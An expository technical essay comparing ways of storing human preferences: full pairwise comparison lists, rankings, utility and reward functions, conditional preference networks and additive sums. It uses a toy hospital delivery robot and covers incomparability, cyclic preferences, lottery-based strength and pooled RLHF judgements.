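# How to store human preferences: full lists of pairwise comparisons or compact utility and reward functions

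## Comparisons, utilities and rewards: what is being stored

A preference is a judgement that one outcome is better than another, or at least as good. There are two basic ways to record a person's preferences over possible courses of events. One is to keep a full list of answers, one for every pair of outcomes. The other is to store something much smaller, usually a function that gives each outcome a number, and work out the answer for a pair when needed. The choice matters a lot in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, name two main approaches to representing preferences: utility functions, which evaluate alternatives singly, and preference relations, which compare them in pairs.

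A utility or reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it represents. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain this using the linguistic distinction between an expression's form and its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but mean much the same thing. Likewise, two sets of numbers can differ everywhere and still represent the same ordering of outcomes. On this view, the preferences are the content and the numbers are one way of writing it down. Anyone who starts from the content then has to ask how long the written version will be, a question that Abel and Ho say work on goals has largely neglected so far.

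### Trajectories, policies and lotteries

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can be in the street, the lobby or the ward, and can move slowly or fast in each place. The place is the *situation* (called a "state" in the technical literature), the speed is the *action*, and a situation together with an action makes one step. A job lasts five steps, and this number is the *horizon*. The robot's next place depends on chance, since calls come in and lifts fill up, and perhaps also on its speed. Any place can follow any other.

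A *trajectory* is one complete course of events, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. Here are two:

- Run A: street fast, lobby fast, ward slow, ward slow, lobby fast.
- Run B: street fast, lobby fast, ward fast, ward fast, lobby fast.

The ward manager looks at both runs and prefers Run A, because a fast robot can knock a patient over. That is one *pairwise comparison*. A full list holds an answer for every pair of trajectories, about thirty million answers even for this toy robot.

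The robot cannot choose Run A directly, because part of what happens depends on chance. It can instead follow a *policy*, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. "Fast everywhere except on the ward" is a policy, and Run A is one possible result of following it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) also allows policies that depend on earlier steps and policies that choose actions at random.

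Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. For the robot, the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

$$
d_\pi(\tau)=\mu(s_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\cdots p(s_5\mid s_4,a_4)\,\pi(a_5\mid s_5),
$$

where μ gives the chance of each starting place, π the chance that the policy picks a given speed there, and p the chance of each next place. If all three places were equally likely at every step, the policy "fast except on the ward" would give a probability of 1/243 to each of the 243 trajectories that fit it, Run A among them, and zero to all others.

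### Complete, partial and cyclic preferences

A person's *preference relation* is the set of all their "at least as good as" judgements about pairs of outcomes. If they judge A at least as good as B and B at least as good as A, they consider the two equally good. If they make only the first judgement, they strictly prefer A. The relation is *complete* when they have made at least one of these judgements for every pair.

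People's preferences have gaps. Suppose one run reaches the ward early but fast, and another reaches it late but slowly. The manager may have no settled view on how much delay a little safety is worth. The two runs are then *incomparable*, which differs from being equally good. Any small improvement to one of two equally good runs would make it the better one, but it need not do so when the runs are incomparable. Wirth and colleagues attribute such gaps to judging by several criteria at once. Drago and colleagues allow for them by modelling preferences as a *preorder*, in which every trajectory is at least as good as itself, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A preorder with incomparable pairs is called *partial*.

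The rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C can fail as well. In a *cycle*, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A sensible procedure can produce one. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability, where the better option is the one that wins on two of the three. Suppose option P is best on position, middling on speed and worst on stability. Suppose also that Q is middling, worst and best on the same three features, and R is worst, best and middling. Then P beats Q on position and speed, Q beats R on position and stability, and R beats P on speed and stability. A list of comparisons can store this cycle, but giving each option a single number cannot reproduce it, because P's number would have to be higher than itself.

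### Utility and reward

A *utility function* gives each whole trajectory a number, with higher numbers for preferred trajectories. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is *ordinal*, and scoring two trajectories 2 and 1 is equivalent to scoring them 900 and 3. If the size of the difference between numbers also matters, the utility is *cardinal*.

The gaps between utilities start to matter when an agent has to choose between lotteries, because the standard way to value a lottery is to average the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Drago and colleagues give an example with four trajectories, ranked from best to worst. Policy π produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2; policy π′ produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If the trajectories score 4, 3, 2 and 1, π has the higher expected score, 2.9 to 2.7. If they score 10, 9,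 8 and 1, π′ has the higher expected score, 8.1 to 7.7. Both sets of scores rank every pair of trajectories the same way, so a complete, error-free list of comparisons between trajectories can still leave open which policy to follow.

Comparisons between lotteries can supply the missing sizes of the gaps between utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is unique up to a positive affine transformation. As Abel and Ho stress, the individual numbers still have no meaning on their own, because multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them leaves the preferences unchanged.

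A *reward function* works at a finer grain. It gives each single step a number from the current situation and action alone, and a trajectory's value is the sum over its steps. For the robot, six numbers are enough:

| Place | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 1 |
| Lobby | 0 | 1 |
| Ward | 2 | −3 |

Run A is then worth 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 and Run B is worth 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −3, in agreement with the manager.

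Every reward function yields a utility function in this way, but some utility functions cannot be produced from any reward function. Suppose the lobby has a cleaning mat, and the manager wants the robot to cross it between the street and the ward. Run C has these steps: street fast, ward slow, lobby fast, ward slow, lobby fast. The manager prefers Run A, since in Run C the robot rolls onto the ward with dirty wheels. But the two runs consist of the same five steps in a different order, so their sums are equal whatever six numbers are in the table. A utility function can still rank Run A higher, because it scores the whole run.

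Drago and colleagues use a somewhat richer reward, whose numbers may change from one step of the job to the next. This reward could separate Run A from Run C by adding reward for being in the lobby at step two. But it would not capture the manager's actual concern, because the robot would receive the same added reward in runs where it never goes on to the ward.

### Three tests and the case for reward

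Three tests apply to each of these forms: how much space it takes, whether an agent can use it to make a decision, and whether it yields an answer for choices that nobody has compared.

A list of comparisons does badly on the last of these unless it is full. If it holds only the manager's verdict on Runs A and B, it gives no answer for any other pair. A utility function, as Wirth and colleagues point out, lets an agent evaluate new trajectories without going back to the person. But the function is an estimate, and its errors go into every new answer. Even a full list covers only the world it was made for. If the hospital lets the robot into the pharmacy, the list lacks every run through the pharmacy, while the reward table needs two more numbers.

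The best-known argument for reward comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper on how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. As quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They are comparing it with a policy, not with a list of comparisons. For example, suppose the hospital replaces a lift, and from then on a robot that hurries through the lobby tends to end up back on the street. Under the old policy, the robot still hurries through the lobby. The reward table has not changed either, but the robot can use it to work out that going slowly there may now earn more reward.

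"Succinct" is the easiest of the three adjectives to accept, because a reward function is more compact than a policy and, even more clearly, more compact than a full list of comparisons. "Robust" is more doubtful. Wirth and colleagues accept that a reward function is compact and transferable, but they warn that small changes in its numbers can produce very different behaviour. They also note that some events must be avoided no matter what, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment. An infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. The −3 for speeding on the ward is one such number. It lets two slow steps on the ward more than make up for one fast one, a trade the manager may never have agreed to.

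Whether a reward function transfers depends on where it came from. If the table correctly states what the manager wants, it still applies with the new lift. If someone inferred it from watching a robot or a person at work, it may not, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and describes it as the key issue. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to recommend the right policies after even a slight change in the rules of movement.

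### What each step towards reward gives up

Drago and colleagues put three options in order. An agent can learn a policy directly from preferences, without assigning numbers; estimate a utility over whole trajectories and look for a policy that does well by it; or derive a reward for each step. Each successive option is less able to represent preferences but more tractable, meaning the agent needs less computation to decide what to do.

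Learning directly from preferences preserves the most information about them. The manager can leave a pair unranked if the two seem incomparable, and doesn't have to say how much better Run A is than Run B. However, it is hard to define the best policy from comparisons alone, and the existing definitions can take a great deal of computation to check.

A utility clearly defines a best policy and can still depend on the order of events, so it can represent the manager's wish about the mat. But its numbers also encode *how much* better one run is than another, which the comparisons did not contain; Drago and colleagues call this a bias. Incomparable runs need more than one number each, say one for safety and one for delay, and finding the smallest sufficient set of numbers is computationally hard. Planning is also hard, since the value of a step may depend on everything that came before it.

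A reward removes that last difficulty. Because each step's number depends only on the present place and speed, the robot can plan from where it stands without tracking how it got there, and efficient methods for this have existed for decades. However, the reward no longer accounts for the mat. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train many language models, also normally uses a reward. People compare outputs, a program fits a reward model to their answers, and a second round of training optimises that reward.

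Wirth and colleagues divide the field differently, into learning a policy, a preference model or a utility function. The preference model has no clear place on the ladder of Drago and colleagues. It takes two options and predicts which one the person prefers. It can take less space than a full list of comparisons, and it can still represent cyclic preferences, which a single score for each option cannot.

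The closest thing to a stored list in their survey is a table from work by Wirth and Fürnkranz, with one value for every combination of a situation and two actions. For the robot, that table would have twelve cells, or three without comparisons of a speed with itself and with each pair counted once. It records which speed is better in the lobby, for example, but has no entries for whole runs. A full list over trajectories serves mainly as a standard of completeness. It contains every answer the manager could give about pairs of runs, including the gaps and cycles, so one can judge any smaller form by how many of those answers it reproduces.

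## Counting the space a full list and its summaries need

With three places and two speeds, each step of the delivery robot's job can take six forms, so five steps give 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories. Any N trajectories form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so here there are 30,229,200 pairs. If the ward manager always prefers one trajectory in a pair to the other, each answer takes one bit and the full list takes about 3.8 megabytes. If the manager may also answer "equally good" or "incomparable", each answer needs two bits and the list grows to about 7.6 megabytes.

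Any phone can hold a file of that size. The main obstacle is the manager's time, because completing the list at five seconds per answer would take 4.8 years without breaks or sleep.

A longer job also makes the full list too large to store. With 20 steps there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ trajectories and 6.7 × 10³⁰ pairs. The reward table still has six numbers if it is *stationary*, meaning that the same numbers apply at every step. If the numbers may change from step to step, as in the reward Drago and colleagues use, the table grows in proportion to the number of steps, from 30 numbers to 120.

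### What consistency saves

Much of the full list is redundant if the manager's preferences are complete and contain no ties or cycles, because many answers then follow from others. It is enough to store a ranking of the 7,776 trajectories from best to worst. There are 7,776! possible rankings (7,776 × 7,775 × … × 1), so a code with a different string of bits for each of them needs

$$
\log_2(7{,}776!)\approx 89{,}300 \text{ bits},
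$$

or about 11 kilobytes. The full list uses roughly 340 times as much.

The saving disappears if the manager's preferences can contain cycles, because then no answer follows from any others. Allowing gaps, where the manager has no view on a pair, also removes much of it. For example, the trajectories can be split into an upper and a lower half of 3,888 each. The manager might have no view on any pair within the same half, and for each pair across the halves might either prefer the upper trajectory or have no view. Every such pattern of answers is consistent, because no chain of preferences is longer than one link. There are 3,888 × 3,888 pairs across the halves, and no answer settles any other, so a format that can store every consistent set of preferences with gaps needs at least 15.1 million bits, half the size of the one-bit list.

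### Why a small summary cannot fit every ranking

Six 32-bit numbers take up 192 bits, so a reward table of this kind can represent at most 2¹⁹² of the roughly 2⁸⁹³⁰⁰ possible rankings. This limit holds however the numbers are decoded, because each pattern of bits can represent only one ranking.

Bigger models raise this limit but don't remove it. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is more than enough for any ranking of the five-step runs, but an arbitrary ranking of the 20-step runs takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ bits. A compact summary can only work if the preferences have structure, so that a few facts about them determine the rest.

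A stationary reward assumes that the order of the steps doesn't matter, so it can separate the 7,776 runs into at most 252 groups. The table used for the robot produces only 24 different totals.

In *Unstructuring User Preferences*, Domshlak and Joachims (2012) describe outcomes by n yes-or-no attributes. They prove that a weighted sum can reproduce any ordering of the outcomes, without assuming any structure in the preferences, as long as every combination of values for one or more attributes has its own weight. Leaving out contradictory combinations, this requires 3ⁿ − 1 weights. Ten attributes need 59,048 weights for only 1,024 outcomes, so a plain table of utilities would be smaller.

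Their method stores the user's k comparisons instead of the weights, and calculates an outcome's score from them using a kernel, a technique from machine learning. The computation grows linearly with n and polynomially with k. The counting argument still applies, because k answers are consistent with a huge number of orderings. The method picks one of these orderings, and so fills in the comparisons the user didn't make, by choosing the smallest weights that satisfy all k answers with some margin.

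### How many questions it takes

The number of questions is separate from the size of the result. To rank all the runs, the manager can insert them one by one into a sorted list, repeatedly comparing each new run with the middle of the range where it might belong. This takes at most 92,897 answers, or a little over five days at five seconds each, instead of 4.8 years. No method can guarantee a complete ranking with many fewer, because each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit and the ranking contains about 89,300 bits. By the same reasoning, sorting 1,000 outcomes takes at least about 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. One forum post's figure of 3,000 is therefore too low, and seems to come from using base-10 logarithms.

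If the preferences have a known structure, far fewer questions can be enough. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that every outcome has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that the person prefers outcomes closer to some ideal point. Suppose a chart shows the robot's runs with delay on one axis and risk to patients on the other, so that d = 2. Asking whether the manager prefers Run A or Run B then shows which side of the line halfway between them contains the manager's ideal point. The lines for all pairs of runs divide the chart into cells, with one ranking for each cell. The number of cells grows like N²ᵈ, far more slowly than N!, so the minimum number of questions is only about 2d log₂ N, or about 50 for the robot's runs on this chart.

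Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum on average. It goes through the outcomes in random order and needs a new comparison only if the halfway line crosses the region where the ideal point could still be; otherwise the earlier answers already imply the result. The region shrinks quickly, so after k outcomes the chance that a new comparison's line crosses it is on the order of 1/k². In simulations with 100 outcomes and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of comparisons. If it did as well on the robot's chart, around a hundred answers would be enough.

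Someone who picks pairs at random, instead of letting the algorithm choose them, needs almost all of them to be confident of the exact ranking. In two dimensions, a random half of the pairs has at most about a one in four chance of determining the ranking, so the manager could answer 15 million questions and probably still not have a unique ranking. Getting the ranking approximately right is much easier. Jamieson and Nowak show that if someone correctly ranks m randomly chosen outcomes, any ranking of the whole set that fits both those answers and the known positions gets, on average, a share of pairs on the order of d/m² wrong.

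These results depend on the strong assumptions that the positions are known in advance, there are no ties, and the outcomes do not line up in special ways. Even then, in two or more dimensions, some arrangements can require at least N − 1 questions. The model also covers weighted sums, so the robot's reward table nearly fits it, with the number of times each step occurs serving as a run's coordinates. But runs with the same steps in a different order would share a position, which the theorems do not cover.

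People also make mistakes. If the manager's mistakes are independent, repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps. But a single person may well make the same mistake every time. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm collects indirect votes on two outcomes by comparing each with others that may lie between them.

They tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, placing the signals in two or three dimensions. The algorithm used 14.5 per cent of the comparisons in two dimensions and 18.5 per cent in three, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31 and 29 per cent of pairs. Even the positions fitted to the full data disagreed with the judgements on 23 and 21 per cent. Most of the error therefore came from noise in the judgements or from using so few dimensions, rather than from asking fewer questions.

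### Conditional preference networks

Outcomes often have many features, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each one added. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, show why full lists are impractical using the eleven referenda that Californians voted on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Eleven yes-or-no votes have 2,048 possible results, which form about 2.1 million pairs. Nobody would compare them all, but many voters could state a preference such as "if the new tax passes, I want the library built".

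A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, stores statements of this kind. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe how to build one. For each feature, the user names the other features that affect their preference about it, which are called its *parents*. Then, for each combination of the parents' values, the user ranks the values of the feature itself. In the robot's case, the features are the place and the speed at each step, and the parent of a speed is the place at the same step. The manager gives three rules:

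- On the ward, slow is better than fast.
- In the street, fast is better than slow.
- In the lobby, fast is better than slow.

Each rule applies "all else being equal", so it compares only runs that are identical except for the speed at one step. Changing that speed as the rule recommends is an *improving flip*, and one run is better than another if a series of improving flips leads to it from the other.

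For example, Run B goes fast on the ward at steps three and four. Slowing down at either step is an improving flip, and making both flips produces Run A, so the net ranks Run A above Run B although no rule mentions either run. If one run has the better speed at step one and another has it at step three, no series of improving flips connects them, so they are incomparable under the net.

Applied at all five steps, the three rules directly compare 19,440 pairs of runs. Chains of flips bring the total to 51,273, which is only 0.17 per cent of the full list. The net leaves out every pair whose places differ, including Run A and Run C.

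A net for n yes-or-no features with at most k parents each needs at most n × 2ᵏ rows. Ten features with two parents each would take 40 rows, compared with 1,024 outcomes. The counting argument applies here too. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) notes that, for yes-or-no features, only an exponentially small share of all rankings agree with some net that has no circular dependencies.

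### What goes wrong when the rules interact

The manager might also want the net to rank places, and add the rule that being on the ward is better than being in the lobby, since the robot is there to deliver things. Because the rule holds "all else being equal", including speed, it also makes a fast step on the ward better than a fast step in the lobby. The reward table has the opposite order, with −3 for the fast step on the ward and 1 for the fast step in the lobby. Boutilier and colleagues describe a related effect, in which going against a preference about a parent feature is always worse than going against a preference about one of its children, even if the user never said so.

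The manager could instead make the new rule conditional, so that the ward is better than the lobby if the robot is slow, and the lobby is better if it is fast. This agrees with the reward table, but now the preferences about speed and place depend on each other. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, but also prefers red wine if the dish is meat and white if it is fish. No net without circular dependencies can express these preferences.

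Circular dependencies can lead to cyclic preferences, though the diner's preferences are consistent. Suppose the manager reversed the new rule by mistake, so that the lobby is better when the robot is slow and the ward is better when it is fast. Together with the speed rules, this creates a cycle: slow on the ward beats fast on the ward, which beats fast in the lobby, which beats slow in the lobby, which beats slow on the ward.

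### The price of a small net

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that finding such a cycle and comparing two outcomes are both *PSPACE-complete* for general CP-nets. A computer can solve such problems with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

A program that searches for improving flips needs little memory because it only has to keep track of the current outcome. It can take an enormous amount of time, however, because the series of flips may be very long. To prove the result, Goldsmith and colleagues start from planning problems, where the task is to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They turn each action into a preference rule, so that one outcome is better than another exactly when a plan exists. Some of these problems contain a binary counter that has to count all the way up. With a 50-bit counter,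 the series has more than 10¹⁵ flips.

*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports Domshlak and Brafman's result that comparing two outcomes is NP-hard even without circular dependencies, although some special cases are easy. NP-hard problems have no known method that is fast in every case. Combining several people's nets adds difficulty. Lukasiewicz and Malizia find that, for a wide class of nets without circular dependencies, deciding whether a majority prefers one outcome to another is NP-complete. Deciding whether some outcome loses to no other by majority is probably even harder.

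These are worst cases. With the manager's three original rules, a program can compare two runs by checking that the places match and looking at the speeds one step at a time. Other questions are easy for every net without circular dependencies. To find the best outcome, a program goes from parents to children and gives each feature its preferred value, which takes time proportional to the number of features. Finding an order for two outcomes that does not contradict the net is just as quick. An online shop that only needs to display products in a sensible order can use this method without determining whether the customer prefers one product to the next.

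### Sums over small groups of features

Outcomes are easy to compare when each has a numerical value. Brafman and Domshlak's tutorial on representing preferences, *Preference Handling*, starts from a table with one value per outcome. For n yes-or-no features, the table has 2ⁿ entries. If each feature contributes to the value independently, 2n numbers are enough, two per feature, and an outcome's value is the sum of the n numbers that match its features. A reward function gives the value of a trajectory as the same kind of sum, with the steps as the features.

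The assumption of independence is a strong one. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, anyone who prefers coffee with milk must also prefer tea with milk. Their remedy is to add up values over small groups of features, which may overlap. The value of a holiday, for instance, might be

$$
V(\text{location},\text{facilities},\text{season})=V_1(\text{location},\text{season})+V_2(\text{facilities},\text{season}).
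$$

This sum can represent a preference for the beach in summer and a city in winter. A full table for ten locations, ten sets of facilities and four seasons would need 400 numbers, while the sum needs 80. The sum can't represent a preference that depends on all three features at once, such as wanting an indoor pool only in a city in winter.

For the robot, the groups could be pairs of successive steps. The summary would then contain the six reward numbers and nine more, one for each pair of places that can follow each other. If the new number for going straight from the street to the ward is −2 and the other eight are zero, Run A is still worth 7, but Run C drops to 5. These fifteen numbers represent the manager's wish about the cleaning mat.

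Larger groups can capture more interaction between steps, but they take up more space. A single table for all groups of two successive steps has 36 entries, one for groups of three has 216, and one for groups of four has 1,296. A group of five is the whole run, so its table has 7,776 entries, one utility for each trajectory. Sums over groups therefore cover the whole range between a reward function and an unrestricted utility function, and a designer can choose how much interaction to store.

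Comparing two outcomes with sums only takes some addition, but finding the best outcome can be hard if the groups overlap a lot, because a good choice for one group may be a bad one for another that overlaps it. In a CP-net without circular dependencies, finding the best outcome is easy, whereas comparing two outcomes can be hard. The numbers for sums are also harder to obtain. Brafman and Domshlak think casual users, such as online shoppers, are very unlikely to make the effort to provide the numbers, whereas a statement like "in a minivan I prefer automatic transmission" comes naturally to them.

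For the five-step robot, with n and k as above for CP-nets in general, the sizes and costs are:

| Form | Size | Cost of comparing two runs | Structure assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 30,229,200 answers | One look-up | None |
| Ranking | About 89,300 bits at minimum | Finding two positions | No gaps, ties or cycles |
| Utility table | 7,776 numbers | Two look-ups | No gaps or cycles |
| Sum over pairs of successive steps | 36 numbers | Eight look-ups and a sum | Only neighbouring steps interact |
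| Reward that changes with the step | 30 numbers | Ten look-ups and a sum | Steps contribute independently |
| Stationary reward | 6 numbers | Ten look-ups and a sum | As above, and timing makes no difference |
| CP-net without circular dependencies | 3 rules; in general up to n × 2ᵏ rows | Five checks; in general NP-hard | Each preference depends on few other features |
| General CP-net | Up to n × 2ᵏ rows | PSPACE-complete | As above, but features may depend on each other |

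## Deciding what the summary must keep

Before choosing a compact form, a designer should find out which features the preferences really have and which of them could affect the robot's decisions. Five features are easy to lose when each run gets a single score:

| Feature | What a single score loses | How to detect it | When the loss matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | How much better one run is, if only the order of the scores counts | Offer choices between lotteries | When policies differ in their mix of good and bad runs |
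| Incomparability | The difference between "equally good" and "I can't weigh these up" | Accept "I can't decide", then improve one run slightly and ask again | When both sides of the choice carry high stakes |
| Cycles | At least one answer in each cycle | Repeat the same pairs under known conditions | When the person stands by every answer after seeing them together |
| Differences between people | Who prefers what | Record who gave each answer | When one group bears the cost of another's preference |
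| Doubt | Whether an answer was firm or nearly a guess | Repeat questions and vary their wording | When a mistake is costly and someone could still check |

### Strength of preference

Lotteries can show whether the −3 for a fast step on the ward is reasonable. In the reward table, a run through the same places as Run A, but slow at every step, has a value of 4, compared with 7 for Run A and −3 for Run B. Suppose the manager can choose between the slow run for certain and a lottery that yields Run A with probability p and Run B otherwise. The two options are worth the same when 7p − 3(1 − p) = 4, so a manager who agrees with the table will accept the lottery once the chance of Run A exceeds 70 per cent.

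Suppose the manager insists on 95 per cent, and Run A and the slow run keep their values. Run B must then be worth −53, which makes each fast step on the ward worth −28. Both versions of the table rank the three runs in the same order, so no comparison between these runs could have revealed the error.

The gaps don't always matter. If one policy is at least as likely as another to reach each level of the manager's ranking, its expected score is at least as high whatever the gaps are.

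### Indifference and conflict

A near-tie can mean that nothing much is at stake or that strong reasons pull in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate the two cases with a model of someone who judges an automated system by several priorities. Each priority has a weight and its own complete ranking. For a choice between two options, they add up the weighted evidence for the first, s⁺, and for the second, s⁻, and then compute

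$$
r=s^{+}+s^{-},\qquad \kappa=s^{+}-s^{-}.
$$

If r is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent. If r is at least τᵣ but the size of κ is less than τ_κ × r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose the ward manager gives safety and promptness a weight of 0.5 each. In one pair, the slower run is better by 0.8 on safety and the faster run is better by 0.7 on promptness. Then s⁺ is 0.40 and s⁻ is 0.35, so r is 0.75 and κ is 0.05. In a second pair, one run is better by 0.1 on safety and the two are equal on promptness, so r and κ are both 0.05. With both thresholds at 0.25, the manager is in conflict about the first pair and indifferent about the second. A single score loses this distinction because it keeps only κ, which is the same for both pairs.

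Flanigan and Si prove that this loss is inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model where both thresholds are zero and how well a decision serves each priority doesn't depend on how the system handles other decisions.

To see whether real people are indecisive, researchers re-examined 20 interviews from an earlier study about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant talked through three pairs of patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on two or more of the pairs. The signs included hedging and self-correction, so some of these participants may have hesitated and then reached a settled view. Improving one option slightly is a sharper test, since someone who still can't choose probably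 finds the two options incomparable.

Flanigan and Si also simulated the effects of forcing an answer. They used a learning program based on the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the weights that 40 simulated people gave to five priorities. When these people were indecisive, they flipped a coin, followed the most important priority that favoured either side, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The error in the weights was 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, but in an average decision the learned rules lost only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the utility at stake. In the worst decision, they lost 17 to 39 per cent of the largest amount that could be at stake. Forcing answers may therefore be acceptable for a robot that carries linen, but it is a poor way to write rules for emergencies.

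Letting people say that they can't decide also reduced the number of questions needed. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs up to 2. Forced answers left an error of 0.16 even when they followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and discarding the indecisive answers left an error of 0.34. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning. However, these simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real people might say "I can't decide" to avoid thinking.

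### Priorities that single decisions cannot reveal

Some priorities concern how a system behaves over many decisions, so a question about one decision can miss or distort them. Flanigan and Si show this with two goods and two recipients, which could be two deliveries and two wards. If the manager wants the north ward to get 55 per cent of deliveries and the south ward 45 per cent, the best plan is to give each ward one.

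Suppose a designer asks a manager which ward should get the first delivery. The answer depends on where the second one goes. If the second goes south, sending the first north brings the shares closer to the target by 0.60 on the squared-error measure that Flanigan and Si use. If the second goes north, sending the first south brings them closer by 0.40. A manager who doesn't know where the second will go, and averages over both possibilities, slightly favors north for the first delivery, and favors north for the second by the same reasoning. A program that treats the deliveries as independent then assigns both to the north ward.

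When the target is exactly half each, the two considerations cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that in that case, no number of questions about single deliveries can reveal how much weight the manager gives to fairness.

Comparing whole runs avoids the problem if both deliveries belong to the same run, but it doesn't help with fairness between one day's run and the next. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state such priorities in words, then interpreting their comparisons with those priorities in mind.

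### Cycles in one person's preferences

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which better odds came with a smaller prize. Someone might choose the larger prize when the odds are similar but the better odds when they differ a lot, which can produce a cycle. Tversky screened 18 student volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to such choices. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and concluded that individuals could have cyclic preferences.

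Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences are never cyclic at any one time. Suppose the manager ranks three runs X, Y, Z on the morning shift, Y, Z, X in the afternoon and Z, X, Y at night. Each ranking is consistent, but over all three shifts the manager chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time.

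Their own test allows the ranking to change from one moment to the next, as long as it is always consistent. If P_xy is the probability of choosing x over y, any three options must then satisfy

$$
P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1.
$$

The manager passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose someone else chooses x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 70 per cent. They fail, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, although their majority choices look consistent.

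Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both from the same student. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about that many. In simulations, the test rejected about 77 per cent of data sets generated from randomly chosen violations, so it was not especially weak.

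Most other attempts have had similar results. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* lists several recent studies that did not reproduce his pattern. However, a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues favoured Tversky's conclusions, although Regenwetter and colleagues point out that it did not consider changing but consistent rankings.

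The test can't rule out cycles, because someone who alternates between a cycle and its exact reverse chooses each option in a pair half the time and so satisfies every inequality. Choices between small gambles are also very different from choices made by a rule such as "prefer the run that wins on two of three features", which reliably produces cycles for some options.

Still, a designer who asks about each pair only once and finds cycles should be slow to conclude that they reflect real preferences. Flipping a coin for three comparisons produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of inconsistency. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues with 102 ranked items, reversing a single answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. It is better to ask about the pairs in a cycle again and record the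 conditions each time. If the manager's answers depend on the shift, a utility function with the shift as an extra input reproduces them all. A model that compares outcomes in pairs is needed only if the cycle remains after this check.

### Cycles and camps in a group

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a fixed and consistent ranking. If the three rankings above belonged to three nurses instead of three shifts, majority votes would produce the same cycle. This matters for language models because companies often train them on comparisons pooled from many people.

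*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a probabilistic model of people's rankings, such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three people and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. But it can take many responses for this bound to guarantee a high probability. For four people, the proof shows that the chance of having no cycle is at most (2303/2304)^⌊n/4⌋, which guarantees an even chance of a cycle only at about 6,400 responses.

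The true probability of a cycle can rise much faster. If three people rank everything at random, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, and with 39 responses at least one cycle is more likely than not. Cycles are usually rarer in practice because real people agree about many things. The theorem therefore shows that cycles are a risk with large sets of responses, but finding out how common they are requires actual data.

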